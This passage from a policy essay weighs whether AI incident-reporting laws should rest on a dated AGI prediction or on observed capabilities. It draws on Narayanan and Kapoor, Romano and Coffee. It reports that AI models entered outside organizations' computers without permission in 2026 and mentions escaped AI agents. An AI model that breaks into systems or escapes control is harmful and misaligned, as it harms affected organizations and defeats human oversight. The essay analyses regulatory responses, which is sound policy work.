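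Their argument requires only a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, not the arrival of AGI in a particular year. They accept that most of this preparation would be redundant if progress stalled, and think the money would be well spent even if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting it. That is reasonable if the stakes are as high as they think. But a finance official looking for savings in 2028, just after a missed AGI date, might consider only the 95 percent chance of waste. Government expertise would be easier to cut than a duty that companies pay for themselves.

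In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, good backups help a hospital recover from an attack by a criminal or an escaped AI agent, whether it happens in 2027 or 2040.

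The break-ins of 2026 cast some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control, but they don't weaken the case for backups. Resilience helps less with a disaster from which nobody could recover, which is the kind some supporters of AI laws fear most. Even so, a duty to report incidents suits both plans, because it would give Winter and Bullock's regulators information and reduce the uncertainty that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

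In *Regulating in the Dark*, an article about financial regulation, Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that legislatures in a crisis act quickly, know little about the problem, and often adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared. She therefore wants crisis laws to expire after several years unless the legislature reviews and renews them. John Coffee rejected such expiry dates because the renewal vote would come after the public had lost interest.

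Both concerns apply to California's November proposals. Romano's remedy seems best suited to the emergency shutdown power and the cap on self-improvement, which could do great harm if officials used them badly. Coffee's objection is stronger for a reporting duty that imposes little burden. There, a regular review without an expiry date, like the one in SB 53, would correct mistakes with less risk.

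### One duty with two findings

Suppose a state passes a law in early 2027 that makes large developers report, within 15 days, any case in which their models enter another organization's computers without permission. The legislature is choosing between two findings:

- **Dated:** "Artificial general intelligence will probably arrive by the end of 2027, and the state needs reports of dangerous incidents before then."
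- **Capability-based:** "In 2026, AI models entered the computers of outside organizations without permission, and no state law clearly required their developers to report it."

If AGI arrives in late 2027, the dated finding will look wise, and its authors will have more influence over the next law. The capability-based finding will still be true but will describe only a small part of the problem. Legislators would probably replace either version with something stricter, so how long it could have lasted hardly matters. Speed could matter, because if the dated finding had persuaded legislators to pass the law six months sooner, the state would have six more months of reports from the year when it needed them most.

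If AGI arrives in 2035, the dated version's prediction will have failed in January 2028, and the law will have to survive another seven years. The legislature could delete the prediction and keep the duty, but that bill would give opponents a chance to amend the rest of the law. The capability-based version would attract little attention in 2028. It would be more vulnerable later, perhaps around 2031, if reports had stopped coming in and few legislators remembered the incidents of 2026. It would still be more likely to last until 2035, especially if the legislature had added newer evidence. If it did, the state would have about eight years of records on how AI systems get out of control.

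If AGI doesn't arrive before 2045, both findings will be badly out of date. The duty might still survive because it costs little to comply with and nobody bothers to repeal it. To decide whether it should survive, legislators with the capability-based finding could check the reports to see whether models still broke into anything. Repeal would be sensible if models had stopped long ago and tests showed that they no longer could. Legislators couldn't test the dated finding this way, because supporters could always say that AGI was now expected a few years later.

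The legislature could also combine the two approaches without naming a year. It could record what models did in 2026, add that their abilities are growing and that experts disagree about how far and how fast, and require a review of the evidence every two years. That finding would justify the law in all three futures. But it is less exciting than a deadline, and in a year without incidents it might not have been enough to get the law passed.
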